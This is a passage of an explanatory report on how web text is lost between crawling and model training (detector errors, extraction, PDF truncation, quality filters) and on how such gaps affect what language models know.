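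The count of 160 languages in these figures reflects the limit of the language detector, CLD2, which can identify exactly 160 languages, according to Common Crawl. CLD2 gives a page in any other language the wrong label or none. The archive may well hold text in many more languages, although Ranathunga and de Silva took the figures to mean that Common Crawl covers only 160.

The Wikipedia column supports this. Wikipedia had editions in 318 languages at the time, not counting constructed ones such as Esperanto, and all were on the open web. So at least 158 languages had online text that CLD2 couldn't have counted even if CCBot had fetched every page.

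That still leaves about 6,000 languages without a Wikipedia. Many of these probably have very little writing, online or on paper, but neither column shows whether people rarely write a language or write it somewhere else.

### Wrong labels

Newer detectors cover more languages but make many mistakes on web text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers, mostly researchers who speak the languages, label lines from Common Crawl and a corpus made from it. They tested eight detectors on the resulting 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties. They gave each detector an F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the lines in a language and rarely labels other lines as that language.

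The language identifier CLD2 scored 79.3 out of 100 on the 68 test languages it covers, but 49.5 on all 109, because it scores zero on every language it doesn't cover. GlotLID scored 68.6 on the 96 it covers and 60.4 overall. On Bible verses, GlotLID scored 93.0 across 927 languages. For most rare languages, its developers had only the Bible to train it on, so the high score partly reflects testing on the kind of text it was trained on. GlotLID also tends to pick out religious text when it sorts web pages, so a corpus could contain a larger share of religious text in a rare language than the web does.

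Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a blog post about the test set, gives examples of wrong language labels. One detector labeled an English reference to an article about Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. A French list of headings from accommodation reviews was labeled as Maltese.

Such errors matter most for rare languages, because even a very accurate detector can return more false matches than real ones. Suppose that 100 of 10 million pages are in Dagbani and that a detector finds them all. In tests across 1,351 languages, GlotLID wrongly assigned each language's label to an average of 0.006% of the lines in other languages. At that rate, the detector would also label about 600 other pages as Dagbani, so only 14% of the 700 labeled pages would be real. Corpus builders who trusted the label would collect mostly pages in other languages, and they might drop Dagbani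 if they noticed the errors.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues could find so few documents in certain volunteers' languages that those volunteers ran out of text to label. The shortage doesn't prove that the web has little text in those languages, because the researchers chose the documents with existing language detectors, which may have failed to recognise it.

### Bengali, a written language with few web pages

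People have written in Bengali for many centuries. It has roughly 285 million speakers, about 3.6% of the world's population, but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content (Roy and Roy, 2026, *Structural Silence*).

Roy and Roy estimate that English has 67 times as many training tokens as Bengali, but they compare corpora that different teams built in different ways. A comparison within one crawl gives a much larger gap. In Nvidia's *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) got 284.3 billion English tokens and 0.90 billion Bengali tokens from a crawl of autumn 2022, a ratio of 316 to 1. The same crawl yielded more Estonian than Bengali, at 1.24 billion tokens, although Estonian has only about 1.1 million speakers.

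Lack of internet access accounts for only part of this. By the end of 2024, 47.2% of people in Bangladesh used the internet. Even if everyone elsewhere were online, that would only halve Bengali's share, but the actual shortfall is at least sevenfold. Roy and Roy mainly blame the economics of producing content and a lack of investment in Bengali material. Their figures also suggest another reason: only 9.2% of Bangladeshi households own a computer. People can easily write messages and comments on a phone, but they are less likely to build a website on one.

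Much everyday Bengali may be on platforms that crawlers can't read. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of how people discuss gender on YouTube, provides some evidence of this pattern for other languages. It found Swahili in 51% of its sampled comments from Kenya and Hindi in 46% of those from India. YouTube loads comments with a script, so Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, would miss them. The percentages are rough because the study covers one topic and used a language model to identify the languages. Bengali appeared in 5% of the comments from India, and the study didn't include Bangladesh.

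Parmar and colleagues counted tokens after filtering, so some of the missing Bengali text may have been crawled and then filtered out. Nobody seems to have measured how much Bengali text CCBot never fetches. A researcher could do this by checking the archive against an independent list of Bengali sites.

### When a few publishers supply a language

Where a language has little text online, a few organisations can supply a large part of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how many FineWeb-2 pages in each language came from state media:

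| Language | Share of pages from state media |
| --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% |
| Khmer | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% |

Chinese and Russian state media publish a great deal, but there is also a lot of other text in those languages. Uyghur has much less other text, and state outlets account for more than one in six of its pages, so a model trained on this corpus would get much of its written Uyghur from official news. The corpus was filtered, and the filters may favour well-edited news over forum posts, so state media may have a smaller share of the raw crawl.

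The supply can also be very irregular. *Infini-News* plots monthly volumes for five low-resource languages in Common Crawl's separate news crawl. In some months the crawl found only one suitable publisher, or none. A corpus's text in such a language may therefore depend on whether one newspaper's server was working.

### Homepages, news and blogs

Even in well-covered languages, some kinds of text are scarce. Parmar and colleagues classified the documents in every Common Crawl snapshot available up to August 2023, more than 90 in total. They trained one classifier on 25,000 human-labelled pages to recognise 11 types of document, and another to recognise 27 subjects.

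Over 65% of the documents were news articles, blogs or the websites of organisations, products and individuals. Conversation was scarce, and finance, law and science were among the least common subjects. The researchers recommend adding these from other sources, such as company filings, court records and academic papers.

The broad pattern is probably right, but the classifiers make it look more exact than it is. When people checked the subject classifier on 500 documents, it was right on 77.9%. With more than a fifth of the labels wrong, the estimate for a rare subject could be well off, for the same reason as with rare languages. The conversation category is also fairly narrow. It covers exchanges such as interviews and podcast transcripts, but not comments on social media and blogs, which have their own category.

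A small share of a crawl can still be a lot of text, since one per cent of the November 2026 crawl would be 22 million pages. A small share also doesn't prove that anything is missing, because there may be far more companies with a home page than courts that publish judgments.

There is little newer evidence to check this map against. The September 2025 sample looked much like the popular web, where shopping sites are the largest group at 18.6% and education sites, a category that includes science, are among the next largest. These categories describe whole sites, whereas Parmar and colleagues labelled each document separately, so the sample neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that science is scarce. A university's site, for example, counts as education even if most of its pages are staff profiles and term dates.

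Mortazavi and colleagues argue that Persian doesn't lack text in general, and one web-based corpus alone has 72.9 billion tokens. But they warn that clinical notes, contracts, private dialogue and regional usage can still be sparse. These gaps partly overlap with those that Parmar and colleagues found.

The scarce kinds of text are probably scarce for different reasons:

| Scarce text | Most likely cause | Other possible causes |
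| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | People speak it and never write it down | Closed chat groups; comments that load by script |
| Science | Journals behind paywalls | Scholarly repositories that CCBot fetches only in part |
| Law | Paid databases and search forms | Old judgments that exist only on paper |
| Finance | Filings behind search forms | Confidential company documents |

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, so this account of the causes is a judgement based on how these materials are usually published. Quality filters are unlikely to explain why science and law are thin. Parmar and colleagues found that science, health and law had the largest shares of high-quality documents, so a quality filter should make these subjects more common in the corpus than in the crawl.

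### Spoken and practical knowledge

Text that nobody has written is the hardest gap to fill, because someone has to record it first. *VAANI* (2026) describes a project that records speech district by district in India. These are the totals for four of its languages:

| Language | Districts | Hours recorded | Hours transcribed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 153 | 14,868 | 957 |
| Bengali | 67 | 2,378 | 155 |
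| Lepcha | 1 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Desia | 1 | 7.4 | 0 |

Only about 6% of the Hindi recordings have a transcript, and the rest can't be added to a text corpus until a person or a speech recogniser transcribes them. The Lepcha recordings have no transcripts at all, so on their own they can't be used to train a recogniser to transcribe the language. At a typical 150 words a minute, transcribing them would produce about 68,000 words. A model wouldn't learn much Lepcha from that, but it could be a large addition if the language has little other text online.

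The project sampled languages, not occupations, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for the knowledge of any trade. The harbour museum's retired pilot can at least show why a single figure for a trade would be misleading:

| What the pilot knows | Where the knowledge is | What would bring it into a corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to read a tide table | On many websites | An ordinary crawl |
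| How deep the channel was in 1974 | In a logbook in the museum's storeroom | Scanning and publishing the logbook |
| How the north sandbank moves after a gale | On the cassette | Transcribing and publishing the recording |
| How a ship handles when the water gets too shallow | Nowhere outside the pilot's head | An interview, which may capture only part of it |

A model could therefore answer general questions about piloting but have no information about this harbour. Trades with a large online audience, such as car repair, probably have more of their knowledge in the first row. Local practices with few practitioners have more in the other three rows, where a better crawler wouldn't help.

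### Adding seeds for under-served languages

Common Crawl can look for pages that have few links to them by adding seeds, the addresses where a crawl starts. An earlier side crawl started partly from 2 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. Common Crawl must have already known of those pages and identified their languages, so this method works best for languages that are at least partly covered.

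Common Crawl's Web Languages Project asks speakers to suggest sites instead. Common Crawl reports that 67 people made 266 contributions between October 2024 and September 2025, adding over 4,700 non-English addresses to the seed list. That is tiny next to the billions of addresses in a crawl, but one good seed can lead to a whole group of sites. CCBot may still not fetch much of them, because its crawl budget depends on harmonic centrality, which favours a narrower range of domains.

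Common Crawl has reported how many addresses it added, but apparently not how many extra pages they brought in. To measure this, it could count the pages that CCBot reached only through those addresses and ask speakers to check a sample. The published language shares can't replace that check, because they would show no gain for a language outside the 160 that CLD2 detects, even if the project found thousands of pages in it.

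## How much text is lost after a page has been fetched?

A page can be missing from a training corpus even though Common Crawl has a complete copy of it. Someone who searches only the corpus may blame the crawler and ask for a larger crawl budget, when a different extractor or filter would have kept the page.

### Looking up one page twice

To find out where a page went missing, a researcher can look up its address in the crawl's index and then in the finished corpus. The worked example in Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, a guide to the index, is the "Get Started" page on the organisation's own site. The index for October 2025 lists two captures of it:

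| Field | First capture | Second capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address | With "www" | Without "www" |
| Time of capture | 14 October, 22:02:59 | 16 October, 19:21:09 |
| Status code | 200 | 200 |
| Type of file | HTML | HTML |
| Main language | English | English |
| Stored size | 12,675 bytes | 12,695 bytes |

CCBot therefore fetched the page successfully twice. The index also gives each capture's position in the archive, so the researcher can download that one record and check whether what the server sent includes the page's text. This check is useful because a page whose text appears only after scripts run also returns status 200.

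The second lookup is in the corpus. FineWeb's documents can be traced to a particular crawl and capture time, as the sample record in the *FineWeb Datasheet* shows. The researcher first checks that the corpus uses the October 2025 crawl, and then looks for the address and the two times. The combined results point to different causes:

| Crawl index | Corpus | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
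| No capture in any crawl the corpus uses | Missing | CCBot never fetched the page |
| Only captures with an error status | Missing | CCBot asked, but the server didn't supply the page |
| Status 200, marked as truncated | Missing or incomplete | The file exceeded the size limit |
| Status 200, complete | Missing | The builder lost it in extraction, filtering or deduplication |
| Status 200, complete | Present | The page survived, perhaps without its tables or comments |

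The truncation mark is in a second index, which Common Crawl's *URL Index* describes. Each crawl has its own CDXJ index, so checking a corpus made from many crawls takes many lookups. An empty result does not quite prove that a page is absent from the crawl, because Common Crawl hides some addresses at publishers' request.

A page's text can also be in the corpus when its address is not. Deduplication would probably keep only one of the two "Get Started" captures, and a search for the other address would then fail. Searching for a distinctive sentence as well avoids mistaking this for lost text.

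### How an extractor picks out the main text

Most extractors use fixed rules. One called jusText divides a page into blocks and judges each by its length, how much of it consists of links, and how many stopwords it contains. Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of", which ordinary sentences are full of. Suppose that the harbour museum has a page about a flood. Rules of this kind would probably treat its blocks as follows:

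| Block | Features | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menu | Short, all links | Dropped |
| Three paragraphs about the night of the flood | Long, many stopwords | Kept |
| Hourly table of water levels | Numbers, almost no stopwords | Dropped |
| List of flooded streets | Short lines, few stopwords | Dropped |
| Visitor's comment: "Gran's shop too!" | Very short | Dropped |

Another extractor, trafilatura, tries to keep lists, tables and comments, and can fall back on jusText. A third, resiliparse, uses simple rules about HTML tags and is much faster. FineWeb's builders used trafilatura, DCLM's used resiliparse, and Nvidia used jusText for its Nemotron-CC corpus. C4's builders didn't run an extractor and instead took Common Crawl's ready-made text, which included menus.

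*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, compares these methods on about 900,000 pages. With trafilatura or resiliparse, the average document was at most half as long as in Common Crawl's own text files. Much of the missing text was menus, standard notices and copyright lines, so builders don't lose half of the useful text. Removing this material seems to improve models. In a test reported in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on Common Crawl's text averaged 40.6% on a set of benchmarks, while those trained on text from the three extractors averaged between 44.0% and 44.7%.

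### Different extractors, different pages

Those three scores are very close. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) checked whether the extractors also led to the same pages being kept. They ran all three on the same raw Common Crawl pages, put each set of texts through DCLM's filters and deduplication, and compared the pages that survived.

Of the pages that survived with at least one of the three extractors, only 39% survived with more than one. One likely reason is that the quality classifier scores the extracted text, not the page. If one extractor leaves in a few lines of menu and another doesn't, the same article can pass with one extractor and fail with the other. Deduplication may add to the differences by keeping different copies of the same text.

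Li and colleagues then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from each corpus:

| Extractor | Tokens that survived | Average score on standard language tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| resiliparse | 193 billion | 42.6 |
| trafilatura | 135 billion | 41.9 |
| jusText | 124 billion | 41.2 |
| All three combined | 283 billion | 43.1 |

The differences in score are probably noise, since repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about a point, but the 47% gain in text over resiliparse alone is real. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*, a news report on the study, leads with a larger gain of 71%. That figure comes from a bigger experiment in which the researchers also kept the best 15% of pages from two of the extractors, rather than the best 11%. A second round of deduplication reduced the gain to 58%.

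The researchers say that performance held steady, and the average score did. But in the larger experiment, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 52.9 to 50.8. Lowering the pass mark for resiliparse alone gave a similar amount of text and a lower MMLU score, 47.4. Combining extractors therefore looks like the better way to get more text, though it may lower some scores.

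The choice matters much more for tables and code. The researchers collected pages containing data tables and pages containing code, extracted them in all three ways, and added them to the training text of 7-billion-parameter models:

| Extractor used for the added pages | Score on questions about tables | Score on writing code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| resiliparse | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| trafilatura | 3.7 | 24.0 |
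| jusText | 1.6 | 21.4 |
| No such pages added | 1.1 | 22.5 |

In the samples the researchers inspected, the jusText extractor usually removed tables altogether and often removed code. Trafilatura kept the outline of a table but sometimes lost the cell contents, and it stripped the indentation from code. The result for code is less certain than the one for tables, because when the researchers trained models from scratch instead of continuing from a partly trained one, the models did best without the added code pages.

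### Pages that yield little text

More broadly, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that 58% of Common Crawl's captures yielded at least 500 characters of main text. The other 42% includes login forms, navigation pages and short pages, so not all of it is lost text. The study used trafilatura, and another extractor would give a somewhat different figure.

The share was fairly stable across crawls, ranging from 54.7% to 63.1%. It also varied little with how well linked a domain was. Among text pages, it was 60.8% for the most central domains and 56.1% for the least central 90%. By this measure, extraction doesn't seem to affect obscure sites much more than famous ones.

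### What the size limit does to PDFs

CCBot stops downloading a file at a fixed size, partly to avoid getting stuck on endless data such as a radio stream. When Common Crawl raised the limit from 1 MiB to 5 MiB, the share of files cut short fell from 2.2% to 0.04% for HTML pages and from 25.7% to 6.8% for PDFs, as Nagel and Vaughan (2025) report in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*. PDFs are larger because they contain fonts and images as well as text.

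Counting files makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the longest documents are the likeliest to be cut. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured this for Common Crawl, where he works. He used 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete copies of the truncated files also exist:

| Size limit | Share of PDFs cut short | Share of all the text that is in those PDFs |
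| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MiB | 23.1% | 63.1% |
| 5 MiB | 5.9% | 30.2% |

A builder usually can't use even the first part of a truncated PDF. The cut tends to remove the table that lists where each page's contents are. One widely used program, PDFium, failed to open 96.7% of the files cut at 1 MiB. Another, PyMuPDF, rebuilt the table and opened nearly all of them, but 72.4% gave no text because the contents of the pages lay beyond the cut. A builder who checks only whether files open would miss this failure.

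PyMuPDF recovered 11.4% of the text in the truncated files and PDFium recovered 1.4%. The share of all PDF text lost is then:

share lost = share in truncated files × (1 − share recovered)

This gives a loss of 63.1% × (1 − 0.114), or about 56%, for PyMuPDF and about 62% for PDFium. Foppiano also cut the files at 5 MiB and found that PyMuPDF and PDFium recovered 13.2% and 2.4%, respectively, of the text in the files that were still truncated. The same formula gives a loss of roughly 26% to 29% at this limit. This estimate is for files from 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on a crawl made under the new limit.

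The remedy is to download the truncated files again. For the corpus described in *FinePDFs* (2025), Hugging Face listed 303 million truncated PDFs from Common Crawl, downloaded 162 million of them again, and found 137 million of those usable, or 45% of the list. The success rate was lowest for the oldest crawls because so many of their links had died. If a truncated PDF is no longer on its site, the missing text may be permanently lost.

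Together with 1.3 billion PDFs that Common Crawl had stored whole, these files made up a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. PDFs are only about 0.6% of a crawl's files, and most earlier corpora left them out. Much of the gain therefore came from text that Common Crawl already had in full.

Extraction can also add text. When Hugging Face used a vision model to read scanned documents, the model invented a fluent paragraph on about 0.1% of pages, mostly ones that were blank or contained only a picture. The team built a check to find and delete the invented text.

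### The C4 blocklist

The best-known audit of a filter concerns C4, the corpus that Google made from the April 2019 crawl. Google dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which someone had first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this step:

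| Version | Documents | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pages identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist as well | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining tokens. The documents it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those it left. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so a novel or a medical review is more likely to be removed than a short advert.

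The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into groups by their vocabulary. Only 31% were in groups of mostly sexual content, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

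Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate each document's variety of English:

| Estimated variety of English | Share removed by the blocklist |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The model learned these categories from tweets and census data for the places they came from, so its labels for web pages are rough. It might, for example, label some pages by their slang or swearing rather than their dialect. That would exaggerate the gap, but the gap is very large.

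Only 0.07% of C4's documents are labeled as African American English, and without the blocklist the share would still be only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must therefore come from earlier filters, from the crawl, or from people using this variety mainly in speech and on social media.

### Whose writing scores well?

Later builders relied more on quality classifiers, which also favor some kinds of text over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested a copy of the filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also didn't match other measures of quality, such as a news source's accuracy or a book's literary prizes.

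For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million pages on which website owners describe themselves. They inferred the owners' interests, occupations and locations where they could, and applied ten filters to the pages. Some quality classifiers filtered largely by topic, and some language detectors missed English from certain parts of the world.

These findings don't transfer directly to newer classifiers, which learn from different examples. The Allen Institute for AI trained the classifier described in *Olmo 3* (2025) to give higher scores to text that resembles answers to questions and conversations with chatbots. Hugging Face likewise concluded that the DCLM classifier mainly finds questions, answers and instructions. Hugging Face's own educational classifier scores text by how useful it would be for teaching children up to grade school. Even a well-written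 court judgment or engineering report could score badly on either measure.

### What newer pipelines changed

Many builders of newer corpora have dropped some of the cruder rules. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus that keeps only one of C4's rules, the one that removes text without end punctuation. Hugging Face used almost no such rules on its PDFs, noting that an earlier rule against the character "{" had removed many pages with code. Nvidia does not apply the simple rules to pages that its classifiers select.

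Others try to repair text before filtering it. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, gives examples of pages that later filters would have removed without a clean-up step. *Dripper* (2025) describes an extractor that uses a small language model instead of fixed rules.

Olmo 3 also uses quality scores differently. It sorts pages into 24 topics and ranks them within each topic, so pages about sport are ranked only against other pages about sport. It repeats the best pages up to seven times and drops the worst. Ranking within topics protects topics that the classifier scores low, but not unusual writing within a topic. The balance of topics was set by testing small models on benchmarks, which greatly increased the share of science and software.

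Old filtering rules still cause surprisingly large losses. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of text meant to sabotage AI training, also ran 2,000 genuine technical documents from seven open-source projects through several pipelines for comparison. FineWeb's filters kept only 0.3% of them, while C4's kept about half. FineWeb lost so many because of a formatting rule that DeepMind had devised for its Gopher model, not because of what the documents said. Seven projects are a narrow sample, but a builder who finds little software documentation in FineWeb should suspect this rule before the crawler.

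### Comparing the stages

The available figures give a rough idea of how much disappears at each stage:

| Stage | Crawls | Share that survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known addresses that Common Crawl tried to fetch | 2023 | About 16% |
| Attempted addresses that it fetched | 2023 | About 75% |
| Captures with at least 500 characters of main text | 2019 to 2026 | 58% |
| English pages that passed C4's filters | April 2019 | 33% |
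| Web documents that passed Olmo 3's filters | Many crawls | 15% |
| Filtered Olmo 3 documents left after deduplication | Many crawls | 25% |

Multiplying these shares would give a meaningless total, because they describe different pages. Even the same filters can give different results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that C4's filters kept 46.8% of a sample of English pages, not 33%, and that FineWeb's kept 33.2%.

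Olmo 3's counts can be combined because each stage starts with the documents left by the last. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and had 38.7 billion after filtering and 9.7 billion after deduplication, or 3.8% of the original number. The 96% drop in documents doesn't mean that 96% of the information was lost, because Common Crawl captures many pages repeatedly over the years, and removing the repeats loses little text.

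The same team's own crawl for academic PDFs shows the stages more clearly:

| Stage | PDFs left |
| --- | --- |
| Different PDFs fetched | 238 million |
| After removing non-English files, spam and failed extractions | 160 million |
| After removing near-duplicates | 156 million |
| After removing documents with private personal data | 148 million |
| After further rules on content | 108 million |

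More than half of the PDFs were lost after being fetched, and very few of those were duplicates. The last step removed 40 million. Its rules exclude any document that is more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, so a harbour's complete tide record would be removed even if the crawler, the size limit and the extractor had left it intact.

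## Does text missing from the corpus make a model ignorant or biased?

How fairly a corpus represents the web depends on how much the missing pages differ from the ones that remain. A corpus that lacks most of the web can therefore be more representative than one that lacks only a little.

### The arithmetic of missing text

Suppose that people in the harbour museum's town have published 1,000 pages about a plan to dredge the harbour, and a researcher wants to know what share of them support it. If the researcher sees only the pages in a crawl, the error is:

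average over seen pages − average over all pages = missing share × (average over seen pages − average over missing pages)

Here the average is the share of pages that support the plan. The formula holds because the average over all pages combines the averages of the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Two crawls of the town could give very different results:

| | Crawl A | Crawl B |
| --- | --- | --- |
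| Seen pages that support the plan | 48 of 100 (48%) | 468 of 900 (52%) |
| Missing pages that support it | 432 of 900 (48%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All pages that support it | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 478 of 1,000 (47.8%) |
| Error | 0.9 × (48 − 48) = 0 points | 0.1 × (52 − 10) = 4.2 points |

Crawl A missed 90% of the pages but still shows exactly the right share of support for dredging. Crawl B falsely shows a majority in favor, even though it missed only 10%. Crawl B's error could occur if the town's fishers, who mostly oppose the plan, write in a members-only forum.

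For a yes-or-no property like this one, the error can't exceed the missing share, because the averages for the collected and missing text can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. If a corpus lacks 8% of the relevant text, the overall error is at most 8 points. But the missing share can be much higher for a single subject, since the missing 8% could include everything written about one sandbank.

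What a model learns depends on which pages are missing as well as how many. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, every crawler missed about 98% of the pages. On tests of world knowledge, where random guessing scores 0, the model trained on the classifier-guided crawl scored 0.249, compared with 0.193 for the model trained on random pages and 0.167 for the model trained on the most-linked pages.

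### What reweighting can repair

A corpus builder who knows that a source is thin can give its pages more weight, usually by repeating them in training. Suppose that a third crawl of the town collected half of the pages by businesses, a tenth of those by residents and none by fishers:

| Authors | Pages online | Pages in the crawl | Weight per page | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
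| Businesses | 700 | 350 | 2 | 700 |
| Residents | 200 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Fishers | 100 | 0 | None works | 0 |

A group's weight is the number of its pages online divided by the number in the crawl. The crawl has no pages by the fishers, so their weight would require dividing by zero, and no weight can increase a count of zero. The builder also needs an estimate from outside the crawl of how many pages each group has published.

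Even for the residents, reweighting works only if the 20 pages are typical of all 200, because an unusual page would be counted ten times. Repeating those pages can't restore facts that appear only on the other 180, so reweighting helps more with bias than with ignorance.

### How often must a fact appear?

The best-known evidence on whether missing text makes a model ignorant comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

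Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

The count is a rough measure. Of the 300 documents the researchers read, 33% contained the answer and another 27% had some relevant information. But the questions with few documents weren't simply harder, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on them.

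To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment:

1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4.
2. They picked 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every relevant document, about 30% of C4 in all.
3. They trained a second model on what remained and gave both models the chosen questions.

The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first had mostly failed those as well. Losing rare text therefore did little measurable harm to a model of this size. A larger model might have learned from those few documents, so losing them could harm it more.

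The study provides little evidence about facts that are absent altogether, because the researchers dropped any question with no relevant documents. They assumed that a count of zero was usually a matching error.

### Why one lost page seldom matters

BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of documents about a fact grew a thousandfold, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. On that trend, losing half of those documents would lower accuracy by only about 3 points.

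A fact repeated on many pages is also unlikely to disappear from the corpus if the crawler misses pages independently of one another. If it misses half of all pages at random, a fact on one page has a 50% chance of being lost, while a fact on ten pages has a chance of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But pages are often missed together. The museum's 1,800 boat records are all behind the same search form, so a crawler that can't submit the form loses any fact found only in those records, even if ten of them repeat it.

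Combining several web corpora may not help much either. The document counts for the trivia questions in C4 and The Pile, a corpus from EleutherAI, had a rank correlation of 0.95. Facts that were rare in one were nearly always rare in the other, even though different teams built the two corpora.

Facts that appear only once can also lead a model to make things up. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, explain a result that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024. If a corpus contains 1,000 statements of fact and 200 of them appear exactly once, a standard statistical estimate is that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new.

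A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, will then also give about 20% of its probability to statements it hasn't seen. Far more false statements are possible than true ones, so nearly all of these will be false. Leaving out some small terms, the result is:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − calibration error

This lower bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, which a model can't work out from a rule. The bound is smaller for a chatbot that avoids statements it is unsure of, because the chatbot is then no longer calibrated in this sense, and a larger calibration error reduces the bound.

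Deleting facts that appear only once in the training data would be a poor remedy. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose new materials and DNA changes, and the models trained on a higher share of such facts made more correct predictions.

### Rare facts in larger models

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Later results make this estimate look too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

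In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text that precedes it. It counted as recalled only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the answer.

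GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled without reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least visited fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |
| Most visited fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% |

Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5. Much of the largest models' ignorance of rare facts therefore seems to be a problem of recall, which a better crawl might not fix. But even a little-visited Wikipedia page is on one of the easiest sites to crawl, and almost every developer trains on Wikipedia. These results don't show how well the models would do on a local history journal that no crawler has fetched.

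Academic references are a harder test. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the works existed and were relevant. Scores ranged from 0 to 1. For 16 models whose sizes were public, the best fit was:

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. By this formula, doubling the number of works on a topic raises the score by at most about 0.035. Making the model ten times larger raises the score as much as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600.

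Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the test, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. But across all 24 topics, this model's scores hardly varied with the number of works. The task was also harder for the smaller topic, because a model asked for ten relevant works had only 32 to choose from. Smith and colleagues couldn't inspect the training text and used the number of works as a stand-in, so their result is a correlation and doesn't establish a cause.

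*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by Google researchers, concludes that models still fail on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge, although larger models do better on average. That is plausible, but the newer experiments mostly test encyclopedia facts and academic papers. They don't cover the local and practical knowledge that crawls are most likely to miss.

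### Training without sites that refuse AI crawlers

The most direct test of a crawl gap is to train one model with the missing text and another without it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues did this for sites that refuse AI crawlers in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). They started with FineWeb-Edu, which still contains text that Common Crawl collected before many of these sites refused. They removed every document whose site was refusing AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. For a third version, they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4%.

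They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version, so the models differed in the text they saw but not in the amount. These are the scores:

| Training text | Average on ten general tests | Questions about *New York Times* articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sites | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without sites that refuse | 42.8 | 27.5 |
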